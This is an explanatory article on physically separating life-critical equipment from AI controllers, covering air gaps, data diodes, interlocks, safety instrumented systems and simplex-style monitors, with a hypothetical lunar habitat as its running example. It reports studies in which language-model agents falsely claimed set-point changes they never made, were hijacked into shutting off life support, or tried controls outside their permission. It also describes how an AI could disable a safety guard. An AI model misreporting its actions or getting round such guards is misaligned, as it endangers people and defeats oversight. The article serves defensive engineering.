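# Physically separating critical systems from AI controllers: air gaps, redundant control networks and biometric access

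## What is being separated from what

For decades, power stations, hospitals and waterworks have run on automatic controls that follow rules engineers wrote by hand. Some of the software that now advises on or runs this equipment has learned its behaviour from data instead, and nobody can list in advance everything it will do. One response is physical separation, in which engineers arrange the cables, computers, power supplies and doors so that this software cannot reach the equipment people's lives depend on, or can reach it only through barriers that work however the software behaves.

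An *AI controller* is any machine-learning software that issues or shapes commands to physical equipment, from a small predictive model to an agent built on a large language model. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or move physical things, as opposed to office computing. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by NIST, the US standards institute, counts factory controls, building automation and the access systems that open doors as OT. Most of what engineers know about protecting OT comes from plants without machine learning and from dealing with human intruders. Some of that knowledge applies unchanged to AI controllers, because a missing cable blocks software as well as people. Figures on how often human intruders get in are much less applicable.

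### Control loops and the layers above them

The basic unit of automation is the control loop. In NIST's account, a sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller calculates a correction from the reading and a target value, called the set point. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the correction. The next reading reflects the change, and the cycle repeats every few milliseconds to every few minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs fixed logic. People can also take over completely, which NIST calls manual mode.

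One control loop can supply the set point for another, so a supervisory program that never operates a valve directly may still determine the valve's position. Choosing set points is the kind of work that operators now give to AI.

Engineers commonly draw a plant as a stack of layers, following the Purdue model. The table below condenses one in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies.

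| Level | What sits there | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar units | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Models that warn operators of early equipment faults |
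| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management, databases of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computing | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of plant data |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column is reading, predicting or advising. A model comes close to the control loop only at Level 1, where the agencies have lightweight models in mind. They place language models in the business layers, possibly working on data exported from the plant.

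A year later, that picture already looks dated. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change set points on a real air-handling plant of the kind that serves industrial dry rooms. At a working synchrotron, a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays for research, physicists can describe an experiment in plain words and have a language-model system write the code and run it on the machine, according to Berkeley Lab's *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments*. AI control is also a standard function in the version of the CENTUM plant control system that went on sale on 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). AI controllers are still not common, however. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) found very few studies that put a learning controller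 on a real industrial energy system.

### A habitat for six people

One hypothetical example is a sealed habitat, perhaps on the Moon, with six people inside who cannot leave. Its machinery can be modelled on the simulated lunar base in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026), where language-model agents were in charge of a crew of four. The habitat has five compartments of 18,000 litres each, or 15 cubic metres per person. Two machines remove carbon dioxide and one generates oxygen. Other equipment handles pressure, water and ventilation, and the base has separate power stores.

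The imagined habitat also has powered doors between its compartments, and an AI core that schedules oxygen, carbon dioxide removal, power and the doors. In the Purdue model, the gas sensors, valves and door motors are Level 0, each machine's local controller is Level 1, the crew's control panel is Level 2 and the core is Level 3. A radio link to the ground takes the place of the business network. Trouble develops slowly. In Habdank's simulation, the agent worked in four-hour shifts and could switch equipment back on in a later shift while the crew were still alive. A crew able to intervene would therefore usually have some time to do so.

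The habitat example deliberately gives the core more authority than some specialists would, to present a harder case. *Space AI* (2025) calls decision support the most credible role for AI in life support. In that role, the AI forecasts demand, spots unusual trends and recommends actions within a conservative control system.

### Four paths from the software to the equipment

An AI controller can command equipment directly. In *From Data to Valves* (2026), a learning agent decides every five minutes what each valve in a real building's heating and cooling system should do. A language model acts less directly, as Xia (2026) describes in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*. Software turns the state of the plant into text. The model replies with text, and ordinary code parses that reply into a call to one of the functions the plant offers,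 such as running a conveyor. The model has no other way to act on the machinery, so the parsing step is a natural place for a check. Berkeley Lab's system puts a check slightly earlier by writing out a complete plan that a person can review before anything reaches the accelerator.

An AI can also affect equipment through the data that other controllers use. A local controller acts on the numbers it receives and cannot distinguish a measurement from a model's estimate. Yokogawa's new release combines AI control with a function for AI estimation. *ASTREA* (2025) describes an experiment on the International Space Station in which a language-model agent recommended settings for thermal control while safety-critical functions stayed independent of it. In the habitat, if the core wrongly reports a compartment as empty, then even without a bad command, the oxygen controller there cuts the flow as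 designed.

Shared services are easier to miss. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, lists the dependencies that tie plant networks to other networks: login and address services, clocks, certificates, storage, backups, common servers and switches. It includes backup power and generators if someone can control them from the less critical side. Without sending a command to a valve, a core that schedules the habitat's power can stop carbon dioxide removal by switching off a circuit, and a core that hosts the login service can lock the crew out of their own panel.

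An AI can also affect equipment through the people who act on its reports. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 live runs, agents reported set-point changes that they had never made. One agent issued no command for three hours and ten minutes while its messages described five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Network barriers can't close this path, because a crew that believes a false reading on the core's display could turn the wrong valve by hand, however well the valve's controller is sealed off.

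An AI that has a good record as an adviser may not be safe to issue commands. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark, presents the same hazardous task to a model twice, once as a question about what a robot should do and once with the model controlling a simulated robot. Three leading open-weight models carried out the hazardous instruction far more often when they had control, usually after flagging the hazard themselves. Three closed frontier models showed no such gap, though a single reassurance overturned some of their refusals and others were overcautious on harmless tasks. The gap therefore depends on the model, and an operator has to test for it with the controls connected.

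### Three reasons to want a barrier

The simplest reason for separation is that the AI makes mistakes. Xia tested language models on 100 factory situations, comparing each command with a reference answer. Without extra training, GPT-4o got every routine case right but only 41% of the exceptional ones, such as missing parts and failed sensors. In one case, a model should have alerted a supervisor to a stalled conveyor, but it generated a command to run the conveyor in reverse to clear a supposed jam. GPT-4o is long superseded, and training on examples from the same system raised its score to 100%, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. The gap between routine and exceptional cases matters more, because exceptional situations are the ones in which life support is most likely to need a correct decision, and they are the hardest to collect examples of. CISA and its partners add that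 a model can lose accuracy over time as the plant changes and its training data no longer matches.

Another reason for the separation is that someone may take over the AI. In Habdank's simulation, outside messages led some agents to switch off life support. The entire crew died in 35 of 720 episodes, under attacks that Habdank had selected for their effectiveness. An attacker who controls the core can use every channel open to it, including the crew's trust in it.

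The remaining reason is that the AI may pursue its task in ways nobody intended. Joo and Kim give a mild, well-documented example. They gave each agent a goal, such as raising the temperature of a chamber slightly, and permission to change one set point, without telling it which one. A layer of independent software checked every command and rejected 25 of the 61 it received. Fifteen of the rejected commands named a set point outside the agent's permission, and eleven of those fifteen were for the chilled-water setting, which, according to the plant's notes, should be adjusted together with the supply air. The agents could learn their limits only by having commands rejected, so this was not defiance. But Joo and Kim conclude more generally that an agent will try whatever its knowledge of the plant connects to its goal. An agent that knows the plant better will therefore find more controls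 to try. A habitat core with orders to save power might reasonably work out that closing off a compartment reduces the air it has to circulate, and close a door that is somebody's only way to the oxygen masks.

These reasons call for different barriers. A fixed limit on the valve may be enough for a controller that has miscalculated, because it won't try to get around the limit. An attacker will, and an AI with a goal may too if the barrier blocks that goal. The limit gives little protection against either if the AI's own network can be used to edit it, restart the computer that enforces it or cut that computer's power.

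### Segmented, air-gapped, separated, isolated

Several terms for the barrier have different meanings, though people use them interchangeably. *Segmentation* divides a connected network into zones and restricts the traffic between them. An *air gap* is the absence of any data connection, wired or wireless. *Physical separation* means that two networks share no active equipment, such as switches, servers or controllable power supplies. *Physical isolation* also requires the separated system to keep working while disconnected from everything else. The habitat's oxygen controller can have some of these without the others.

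With segmentation, the oxygen controller and the AI core can be plugged into the same switch, where a rule blocks traffic between them. This rule is a setting that anyone who can log in to the switch can delete. ASD's ACSC considers such settings minimally effective for separating vital systems from other systems, but accepts them as an interim measure.

An oxygen controller with no network cable or radio is air-gapped from the AI core, because no data can cross between them. It is still not physically separated if the core schedules its power supply, since the core can stop the oxygen by cutting the power.

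A controller can have its own switch, clock, logins and power, with one guarded link left so that the core can read the oxygen level. The two networks are then physically separate but not air-gapped, because data still passes along the link.

The last step is to cut the link as well. If the oxygen keeps flowing at the right rate for as long as the crew need it, the system is fully isolated. If the controller stalls after an hour because it was waiting for the core's daily schedule, the crew have separation and an air gap but are still in danger. For this reason, ASD's ACSC treats separation as a precondition of isolation and wants operators to find such dependencies before an emergency. Even with a real air gap, TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* notes, people carry files across on USB drives and similar media.

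Positions differ on how much separation a critical system needs from an AI controller. One is that the AI should have no connection to equipment that keeps people alive. Another would let the AI issue commands within limits enforced by separate, simpler equipment, usually modeled on the safety instrumented systems that shut down chemical plants. A third would keep the AI connected through a few narrow, closely watched links, which is broadly the approach of CISA and its partners. The choice between them depends on four questions of fact: whether a separation shown on the drawing holds in daily practice; whether redundant control networks and backup computers fail together; whether biometric access control, which checks a fingerprint or a face before unlocking a door or a panel, admits only the right people; and whether the remaining staff can run the system once the AI is disconnected.

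## The case for no connection at all

Supporters of full separation want no data path from an AI controller to the equipment that most directly keeps people alive. In the habitat, the AI core could plan experiments and run the lights, but it would have no way to send anything to the oxygen generator or the carbon dioxide removers. Data may still flow the other way, since the core cannot change the oxygen supply by reading the oxygen level.

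Most of the arguments for this position are about digital control in general. The most recent official source for it is CI Fortify, a guide to isolating vital systems that ASD's ACSC published on 28 July 2026. CISA (2026) announced it jointly and named the FBI as a partner, and Zscaler, a security company, also lists the British and Canadian cyber security centres. The agencies wrote CI Fortify to counter human attackers, both state-sponsored intruders and criminals. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* mentions advanced AI only as making such attackers more capable. The agencies also ask operators to be *able* to isolate vital systems and keep them running, not to isolate them permanently. Citing CI Fortify in favour of a permanent gap between an AI and an oxygen supply therefore extends it to a different threat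 and to a stricter form of isolation.

### Why give up the connection

In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued that digital systems are useful and dangerous for the same reasons. He wrote that they "grant unprecedented powers" but "also make users less secure" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*). Links that let more people work together also let more intruders in, and gathering data in one place increases what a single attack can steal or corrupt. Danzig advised designers to presume that their systems are vulnerable, remove functions that are merely nice to have, and add safeguards that do not run on computers. An AI controller that can trade oxygen production against battery charge and door positions is useful because it is connected to all three systems, but that connection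 also lets one bad decision affect all of them.

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, turned a similar attitude into a procedure called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. *Countering Cyber Sabotage* (Bochman and Freeman, 2021) describes the procedure. The engineers start with the few events an organisation could not survive and assume that a determined attacker will get in. They trace everything each event depends on to find where someone could cause it, then change the physical design so that digital commands alone cannot cause it. For the habitat, one such event is carbon dioxide building up until the crew die. The procedure carries over to AI controllers fairly well, because the engineers are trying to rule out the event regardless of who or what switches off the carbon dioxide removers.

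The US Congress thought the same idea worth testing, though that is not evidence that it works. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2019 as part of a defence bill, set up a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories to study ways of isolating the energy sector's most critical control systems, including analogue and other non-digital controls. Its sponsors had in mind the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, after which crews could still restore supply by hand. Companies took part voluntarily, and the act does not require anyone to replace digital devices.

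Having no connection is especially attractive for AI because it doesn't require predicting how the software will behave. Anyone who lets an AI send commands through a filter has to anticipate the harmful ones, including commands that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. If there is no path from the AI to the critical system, a harmful command cannot arrive, whatever led the AI to send it, and this remains true if the model is replaced with a more capable one.

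The potential harm from AI control also outweighs the potential benefit. A clever schedule for the oxygen generator might save some electricity, which a larger battery could supply instead, but a bad one could kill six people. This argument depends on the vital function being simple enough for a fixed controller to perform well. Removing carbon dioxide from a small habitat probably is, because the gas builds up slowly and the correct response is nearly always to keep the machines on. The argument is much weaker for a process that conventional controls handle badly, since giving up the AI there might itself cause deaths.

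### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has built much of this thinking into its guidance but less of it into binding law. The binding rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires plant owners to provide "high assurance" that they have protected the computers and networks associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness against cyberattack. They must also protect any support system whose compromise would harm those functions, but the rule does not require an air gap.

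Separation appears in Regulatory Guide 5.71, which describes one way of complying that the NRC's staff accept, though owners may propose others. The draft of its first revision, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), divides a plant's computers into five nested levels. Level 4 is the most protected, the reverse of the Purdue model's numbering. Data may flow only outwards, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, preferably through hardware that physically cannot carry it back. The owner needs a specific exception, a full justification and a risk analysis for any communication that starts at a less protected level. The staff also describe complete "digital isolation", in which a device has no digital path to any other, as a way to meet many of the rule's requirements.

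Public records make it hard to tell how well this has worked. No plant has ever filed a report under the NRC's special rule for cyber incidents, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). But plants have used the general channels for safety and security events instead, so the lack of reports under the special rule does not rule out incidents.

In the same document, the NRC proposes to loosen some requirements. It would cut about 19% of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 and let applicants for new reactors choose an alternative rule that scales protection to the consequences of an attack. It would also let people view sensitive security documents on networked computers, which current rules restrict to standalone machines. The NRC argues that standalone machines are a significant burden and that cybersecurity has matured. These changes were still proposals in late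 October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same executive order. The change for documents doesn't affect reactor controls, but it shows that even a regulator that strongly prefers separation weighs the burden it imposes.

### Finding the minimum vital set

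Operators have to decide which systems to isolate. The guide from ASD's ACSC starts with the minimum set of systems and networks needed to deliver the critical service, and with a delivery target, such as a number of megawatts, based on the needs of the most important customers. Much of a plant falls outside this set. The guide's forerunner, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025), tells operators to decide separately for each service, because some operational technology isn't vital to a given service.

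By rough calculation, the vital equipment in the six-person habitat has to remove six kilograms of carbon dioxide a day, and a replacement has to be working within hours of a failure. An adult breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, which takes up about 0.54 cubic metres at ordinary pressure and room temperature. Six people therefore add about 3.3 cubic metres a day to the habitat's 90. If removal stops, the concentration rises by about 3.6 percentage points a day. It reaches 4%, which US workplace-safety authorities class as immediately dangerous to life or health, in a little over a day, or in little more than five hours if all six people have to shelter in one sealed compartment. The oxygen already in the air would last longer.

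The vital set then includes the carbon dioxide removers, the oxygen generator, the pressure controls, the fans that mix the air, the gas sensors and the crew's panel. It also includes whatever powers and cools them. Laboratory equipment, most lighting and long-range planning can stay with the core.

The boundary is hardest to draw around support systems. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade body, petitioned for a narrower nuclear rule, centred on digital assets that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC (2021) rejected the petition. The industry's worry is reasonable, because every support system depends on others, and an operator who follows those dependencies far enough ends up isolating the whole site. But a rule limited to direct causes would leave out the habitat's coolant pump, whose failure could make the carbon dioxide remover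 overheat and stop, just as a command could stop it.

Designers can reduce the number of systems that need isolation before they start isolating them. Sandia National Laboratories (2026), a US government laboratory, presents a three-tier analysis for new reactors. Engineers first look for ways to eliminate or reduce the consequence through design. They then use passive barriers to deny access to the remaining systems, and rely on active security controls only where some access is still possible. According to *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026), designers can start assigning systems to security zones as early as the system-level design. The habitat could apply the first tier by storing lithium hydroxide sheets, which submarines carry and which absorb carbon dioxide without power or a controller. With enough sheets, the occupants would have days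 instead of hours to respond to the loss of both removers.

### Mapping and replacing the connections

The agencies next want operators to record every connection to the vital systems, including office networks, cloud services, the internet, remote access for equipment vendors, and links to other utilities. For each connection, the operator notes who owns the systems at both ends, what kind of information it carries, and how long the service can run without it. Emergency vendor access also belongs on the list, even if nobody has used it for years.

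For the habitat, the map would show several connections between the core and the air equipment that are unrelated to air. The table shows how the agencies' advice on shared services applies to these connections.

| Connection | What the core could do through it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Daily schedule for the removers | Switch them off, or leave them waiting for instructions | A fixed schedule in each remover's own controller, which the crew can change at the panel |
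| Shared network switch | Block or alter readings on their way to a controller | A switch used only by vital equipment |
| Login service | Lock the crew out of the panel | Accounts stored on the panel itself |
| Clock | Start timed cycles at the wrong moment, or make valid credentials appear to have expired | A clock on the vital network |
| Power distribution | Cut the current to a remover | A separate feed with breakers the core cannot operate |
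| Cooling | Stop a pump until equipment overheats | A pump under the control of the vital network |
| Gas readings | Nothing directly, as long as data only leaves | A one-way link to the core |

The vital equipment's software needs to run on hardware separate from the core's. Data centres often run several virtual computers on one physical machine, and whoever controls the program that divides up the machine can stop any of them. ASD's ACSC also lists document systems that hold settings and copies of a device's built-in software as a dependency. A crew that has to reload a controller needs a copy stored outside the core.

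Sharing passive material is more acceptable. Operators of networks that cover a wide area may use separate strands in the same fibre-optic cable, because a strand can't switch anything off. A fire or a puncture could still cut both strands at once, but that is more a problem of reliability than of control.

The control connections for backup power and cooling are easy to forget, so the agencies want operators to manage uninterruptible power supplies, backup generators, cooling and physical security systems from the most critical network. In many buildings, it would be natural to manage them from a less critical network, because office staff look after the air conditioning and door readers. In the habitat, the battery that feeds the removers and the controls for the equipment room door belong on the vital side, even if the core manages every other battery.

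### How a one-way link works

A data diode is usually an optical link that carries data in only one direction. An ordinary fibre-optic connection has a light source and a light sensor at each end, but a diode has only a source at the sending end and only a sensor at the receiving end. This means no software setting on either computer can make the data flow backwards. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it relies on rules that someone can change.

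The direction of the diode determines what it protects. The NRC's staff put the transmitter on the more secure side, so plant data can leave but nothing can come in. If the diode were installed backwards, the habitat's core could send settings to the oxygen generator without receiving any data back on the result.

Many protocols stop working across a diode because they require a reply. TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic, begins with a handshake in which one computer sends a request, the other answers, and the first confirms the answer. Data moves only after that, and the sender repeats anything the receiver doesn't acknowledge. Across a diode, the answer never comes back, so the connection fails before the sender transmits any oxygen readings. Many industrial protocols also depend on replies, because a supervisory computer requests the latest values from each controller in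 turn. If that computer is outside the diode, its requests cannot reach the controllers.

Engineers get around this by putting a small computer on each side of the diode. The inner one requests readings from the controllers, sends any replies they require, and passes copies of the readings through the diode in a format that needs no acknowledgement. The outer one forwards the copies to the core. The core cannot request a lost message again, so the inner computer numbers the messages and sends them more than once, or adds extra data from which the outer computer can reconstruct missing parts. ASD's ACSC warns that a badly deployed diode can harm operations, for instance by dropping handshakes, and advises operators to get expert help. The inner computer also adds to the equipment that must be maintained on the vital side.

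A diode does not stop the core from misleading the crew, so the crew's panel should take its readings directly from the sensors. If the panel and the core disagree, the crew should trust the panel.

### Interlocks made of wire

Some equipment is awkward to disconnect from the core completely. For example, the crew may want the core to keep operating the doors between compartments, because it moves them many times a day to balance the ventilation. A hardwired interlock can still prevent a specific disaster, such as the core opening a door onto a compartment that has lost its air.

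The interlock could be a pressure switch wired into the circuit that powers the door's motor. While the pressures on the two sides of the switch's thin diaphragm differ, the diaphragm flexes and holds an electrical contact open, so the motor gets no current, whatever command the core has sent.

A software interlock does the same job with a line of code that makes the door's controller ignore opening commands when the pressures differ. It normally works just as well, but an update can change the line, the computer running it can freeze, and someone who controls the network may be able to feed it false pressure readings. The hardwired interlock can't be changed without someone at the door with tools. It is also far easier to check, because its two contacts have only four possible combinations of open and closed, which a technician can try in a few minutes. Even a modest program has more possible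 states than anyone could test.

The hardware has its own weaknesses. Contacts corrode or weld shut, so somebody has to test them, and a technician in a hurry can bypass one with a short piece of wire. A diaphragm responds only to pressure, so it will hold a door closed even when a rescuer in a pressure suit is trying to reach someone trapped on the other side. Designers have to settle such conflicts in advance, perhaps with a hand crank that moves the door without the motor.

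An analogue wire doesn't automatically separate two systems either. The NRC's staff give analogue communication as one way to achieve digital isolation, because a wire that carries a single voltage can't deliver new software or a login request. But if that voltage represents the core's chosen oxygen setting, the core still controls the oxygen, even though it can send only one number.

### Disconnecting in stages

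Operators who have built the separation can plan to cut the links that remain. ASD's ACSC illustrates this with a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in five stages as the threat grows. The company first stops remote workers from reaching operational systems, then stops on-site staff from using remote-access tools to reach them. Next it cuts all connections between operational and other networks, and then the less important links between operational networks. In the last stage, the vital systems run in complete isolation. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage.

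If the habitat's crew copied this sequence directly, they would begin by cutting off engineers on the ground. That makes sense against an attacker coming in over the radio link, but if the core itself were the problem, the crew would lose their only independent source of advice and still be connected to the machine they distrust. A crew preparing for a faulty core should first cut the path from the core to the equipment, and keep a voice channel to the ground that does not pass through the core. They need at least two sequences and a quick way to decide which one applies. If they can't tell whether the core has failed by itself or someone on the ground link has taken it over, cutting the core's links to both the equipment and the ground is safer.

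Gradual disconnection also requires some warning. Governments can often see a conflict or a wave of attacks coming, but a model's mistake in an unusual situation may come without warning. In the worst case above, with six people in one compartment, the crew have about five hours after removal stops, and they may not notice right away. This is probably the best argument for going beyond CI Fortify and leaving the few most vital functions permanently disconnected from the core.

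The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since a test of only some of them may miss dependencies. If the crew disconnected the carbon dioxide removers from the core on Monday and the oxygen generator on Tuesday, and both kept running, they would still not know whether the removers relied on a clock in the oxygen generator, which itself got the time from the core. An hour's disconnection would also not expose a controller that fetches a new schedule every morning, so the crew might begin with a few hours, with spare absorbers ready, and work up to several days.

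After the links are cut, operators should keep checking that vital and non-vital networks cannot reach each other, according to ASD's ACSC. A forgotten route or a reconnected cable can undo the isolation without any visible sign. ASD's ACSC also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan somewhere secure. In a habitat where the core stores the documents, that copy may be the only one the crew can trust.

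### What isolation costs

The agencies name three risks of running in isolation. Systems miss security patches, people outside can no longer see what is happening inside, and staff start carrying files across on removable media, which may be infected. Operators normally scan such media on a dedicated machine, but during a long isolation that machine may miss its own updates. Disconnection also interrupts automatic exchanges with other organisations and forces staff to use manual procedures, so isolating a utility can cause problems for those organisations too.

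Supporters of separation can reply to all of these objections, though some replies are stronger than others. They have a good answer on visibility, because an outward diode can keep sending readings to people who monitor the system from outside. On patches, they can fairly argue that a system nobody can reach over a network needs them less, and that a controller stripped of unnecessary functions has less to patch. That argument fails for ordinary faults, which need fixing however isolated the machine is. The NRC's staff accept updates carried by hand to equipment behind a diode if several different safeguards ensure that the update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way.

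That check is weaker where an AI is involved. A scan for known malware won't catch an unintentional error, and a seal can show that a file hasn't changed in transit but not that its contents were correct. If the core wrote the new schedule for the oxygen generator, an astronaut who carries it across on a memory stick has reconnected the core to the generator. A permanent gap therefore needs a rule about where updates come from, and testers who don't rely on the core's description of those updates.

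The agencies accept that complete isolation may be unworkable for services that run over the internet, for equipment spread across many sites, and where safety requires a connection. They ask operators in these cases to strengthen the boundary and to be able to rebuild vital systems quickly. A network that spans a country may have to use a telephone company's lines, which operators should treat as hostile and protect with separate encryption devices. The habitat is easier to isolate than most systems because everything vital is within a few metres of the people who need it.

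CI Fortify is not binding regulation, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), although the law firm expects regulators, insurers and courts to treat it as a baseline after an incident. The guide was not written with AI controllers in mind, so it omits the drawback that will matter most to people who have already bought one. An electricity company that cuts off its office network loses reports and convenience but keeps the grid's usual controls, whereas a plant that disconnects its AI controller loses the controller itself. If the AI was only reducing energy use, a fixed program can take over and the energy bill goes up. If it was preventing accidents that simpler controls would miss, disconnecting it also creates a hazard, which the operator has to weigh against the hazard of leaving it connected.

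## The case for AI control inside independently enforced limits

Where an AI controller does a job better than any fixed program, some engineers would keep it connected and have a separate, much simpler system monitor the equipment and override the AI before anything dangerous happens. In the habitat, the core could go on balancing oxygen production against battery charge. A small controller with its own gas sensors would restart the carbon dioxide removers whenever carbon dioxide reached a set level, regardless of the core's commands.

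Like full separation, this approach doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. An engineer only has to show that the small controller works even when the main controller behaves as badly as it can. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that this proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the main controller changes.

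### Safety instrumented systems

Chemical plants have run their ordinary controls inside independently enforced limits for decades. A safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers, brings the plant to a safe state when it crosses a limit. If the ordinary controls overfill a reactor, the safety system detects the high level with its own sensor and cuts the current that holds a second feed valve open, so a spring pushes the valve shut. A power failure closes the valve in the same way.

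IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for such systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Engineers who follow these standards assign each safety function a safety integrity level. For a function that rarely has to act, the level depends on its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | With one dangerous demand a year, an accident every |
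|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 years |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |

Much of this probability comes from hidden faults. A safety valve that has stuck open looks like a working one until somebody tests it or needs it. If valves stick at a rate of λ per year and technicians test them every T years, a fault stays hidden for T/2 years on average, so a valve is stuck for a fraction of about λT/2 of the time. With λ = 0.002 and a yearly test, that fraction is 0.001.

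Suppose that an AI controller drives the plant towards an accident once a year. Multiplying that one demand a year by 0.001 gives an average of one accident every 1,000 years. One demand a year is a fairly pessimistic assumption, because IEC 61511 lets designers assume as few as about one dangerous failure in eleven years for an ordinary control system that doesn't itself meet the standard.

A much worse AI makes less difference than one might expect. If it pushes the plant to the limit every week, simple multiplication no longer applies, because the first demand after the valve sticks now comes within days. The accident rate approaches the rate at which the valve sticks, which is 0.002 a year, or one accident in 500 years. Fifty times as many demands have only doubled the risk. (For functions that have to act more than once a year, engineers therefore count dangerous failures per hour instead.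 Frequent use also wears out valves, which the sum ignores.)

All of this holds only if the AI cannot alter the safety system. The figure of 0.001 assumes that the valve's faults have nothing to do with what the AI is doing. If the AI has also disabled the safety system in a fraction q of the dangerous demands, the accident rate becomes

accidents per year = d × [q + (1 − q) × p]

where d is the number of demands a year and p is the probability of failure on demand. With d = 1 and p = 0.001, a q of just 1% brings the interval between accidents down from 1,000 years to about 91. At 10% it is about ten years, and at 100% there is an accident every year. Once q is well above p, a better valve achieves almost nothing.

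An AI can disable the safety system by accident if the two share an engineering computer or power supply. A single fault could also disable both the AI and the safety system. In the 2017 Triton attack, human attackers reached a plant's safety system over a network. AI control inside independently enforced limits therefore also needs physical separation, though around a smaller set of equipment.

Life support is harder to protect this way than a chemical plant, which is usually safe once a spring-operated valve has shut it down. The habitat is safe only while its carbon dioxide removers run, so its safety system would need a power supply and a working remover, neither of which the core can affect. That system would be larger than a valve and harder to verify.

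### AI in the safety standards

Safety standards discourage putting AI inside the safety system. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at level 2 and above. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second is the arrangement this section describes. The certification company Nemko describes the document, a technical report, as guidance with no mandatory requirements.

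A specification that does set requirements is being developed. Its first part covers the same three uses and is to be applied together with existing functional safety standards, according to the listing for *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body. The third part, a set of worked examples, was still a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In the meantime, operators can build the guard to IEC 61508 or 61511 and treat the AI as another source of dangerous demands.

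### Taking over in time

A safety instrumented system usually stops production, whereas runtime assurance aims to keep the machine running. A trusted monitor switches control from an unproven controller to a simple proven one, and may switch it back later. Hobbs and colleagues describe how such a system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unproven controller in this case, and the monitor needed no data about him beyond what the aircraft was doing.

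Choosing when a monitor should take over from the controller is hard. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can keep to the rules. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes can stop it in time. A car travelling at speed v with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it is in the safe set only while the wall is at least that far away. A monitor that measured only the distance to the wall would act too late.

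Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University turned this idea into the simplex architecture in the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a process-control design that has become more important as controllers incorporate machine learning. The architecture has an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a baseline controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that chooses between them. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while the plant is still inside the recoverable set, which contains every state from which that controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. One common rule, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the plant can move in one time step,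 and to switch as soon as the plant leaves the smaller set.

A water tank shows how this works. The tank overflows at 100 cm, and an AI controls an inlet valve that can raise the level by up to 2 cm a second. A monitor reads the level once a second, and the valve takes five seconds to close. While it closes, the level can rise by another 10 cm, so the recoverable set ends at 90 cm. Up to one second can pass before the monitor's next reading, which adds 2 cm. The monitor therefore has to take over at

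100 − 2 × (5 + 1) = 88 cm.

A reading just under 88 cm leaves the AI in control. The level may be just under 90 cm by the next reading and just under 100 cm by the time the valve has closed. If the designers had set the takeover at 90 cm, a reading of 89.9 cm would have left the AI in control. The next reading could have been 91.9 cm, and the tank would have overflowed at a nominal 101.9 cm even though the monitor and the valve both worked perfectly.

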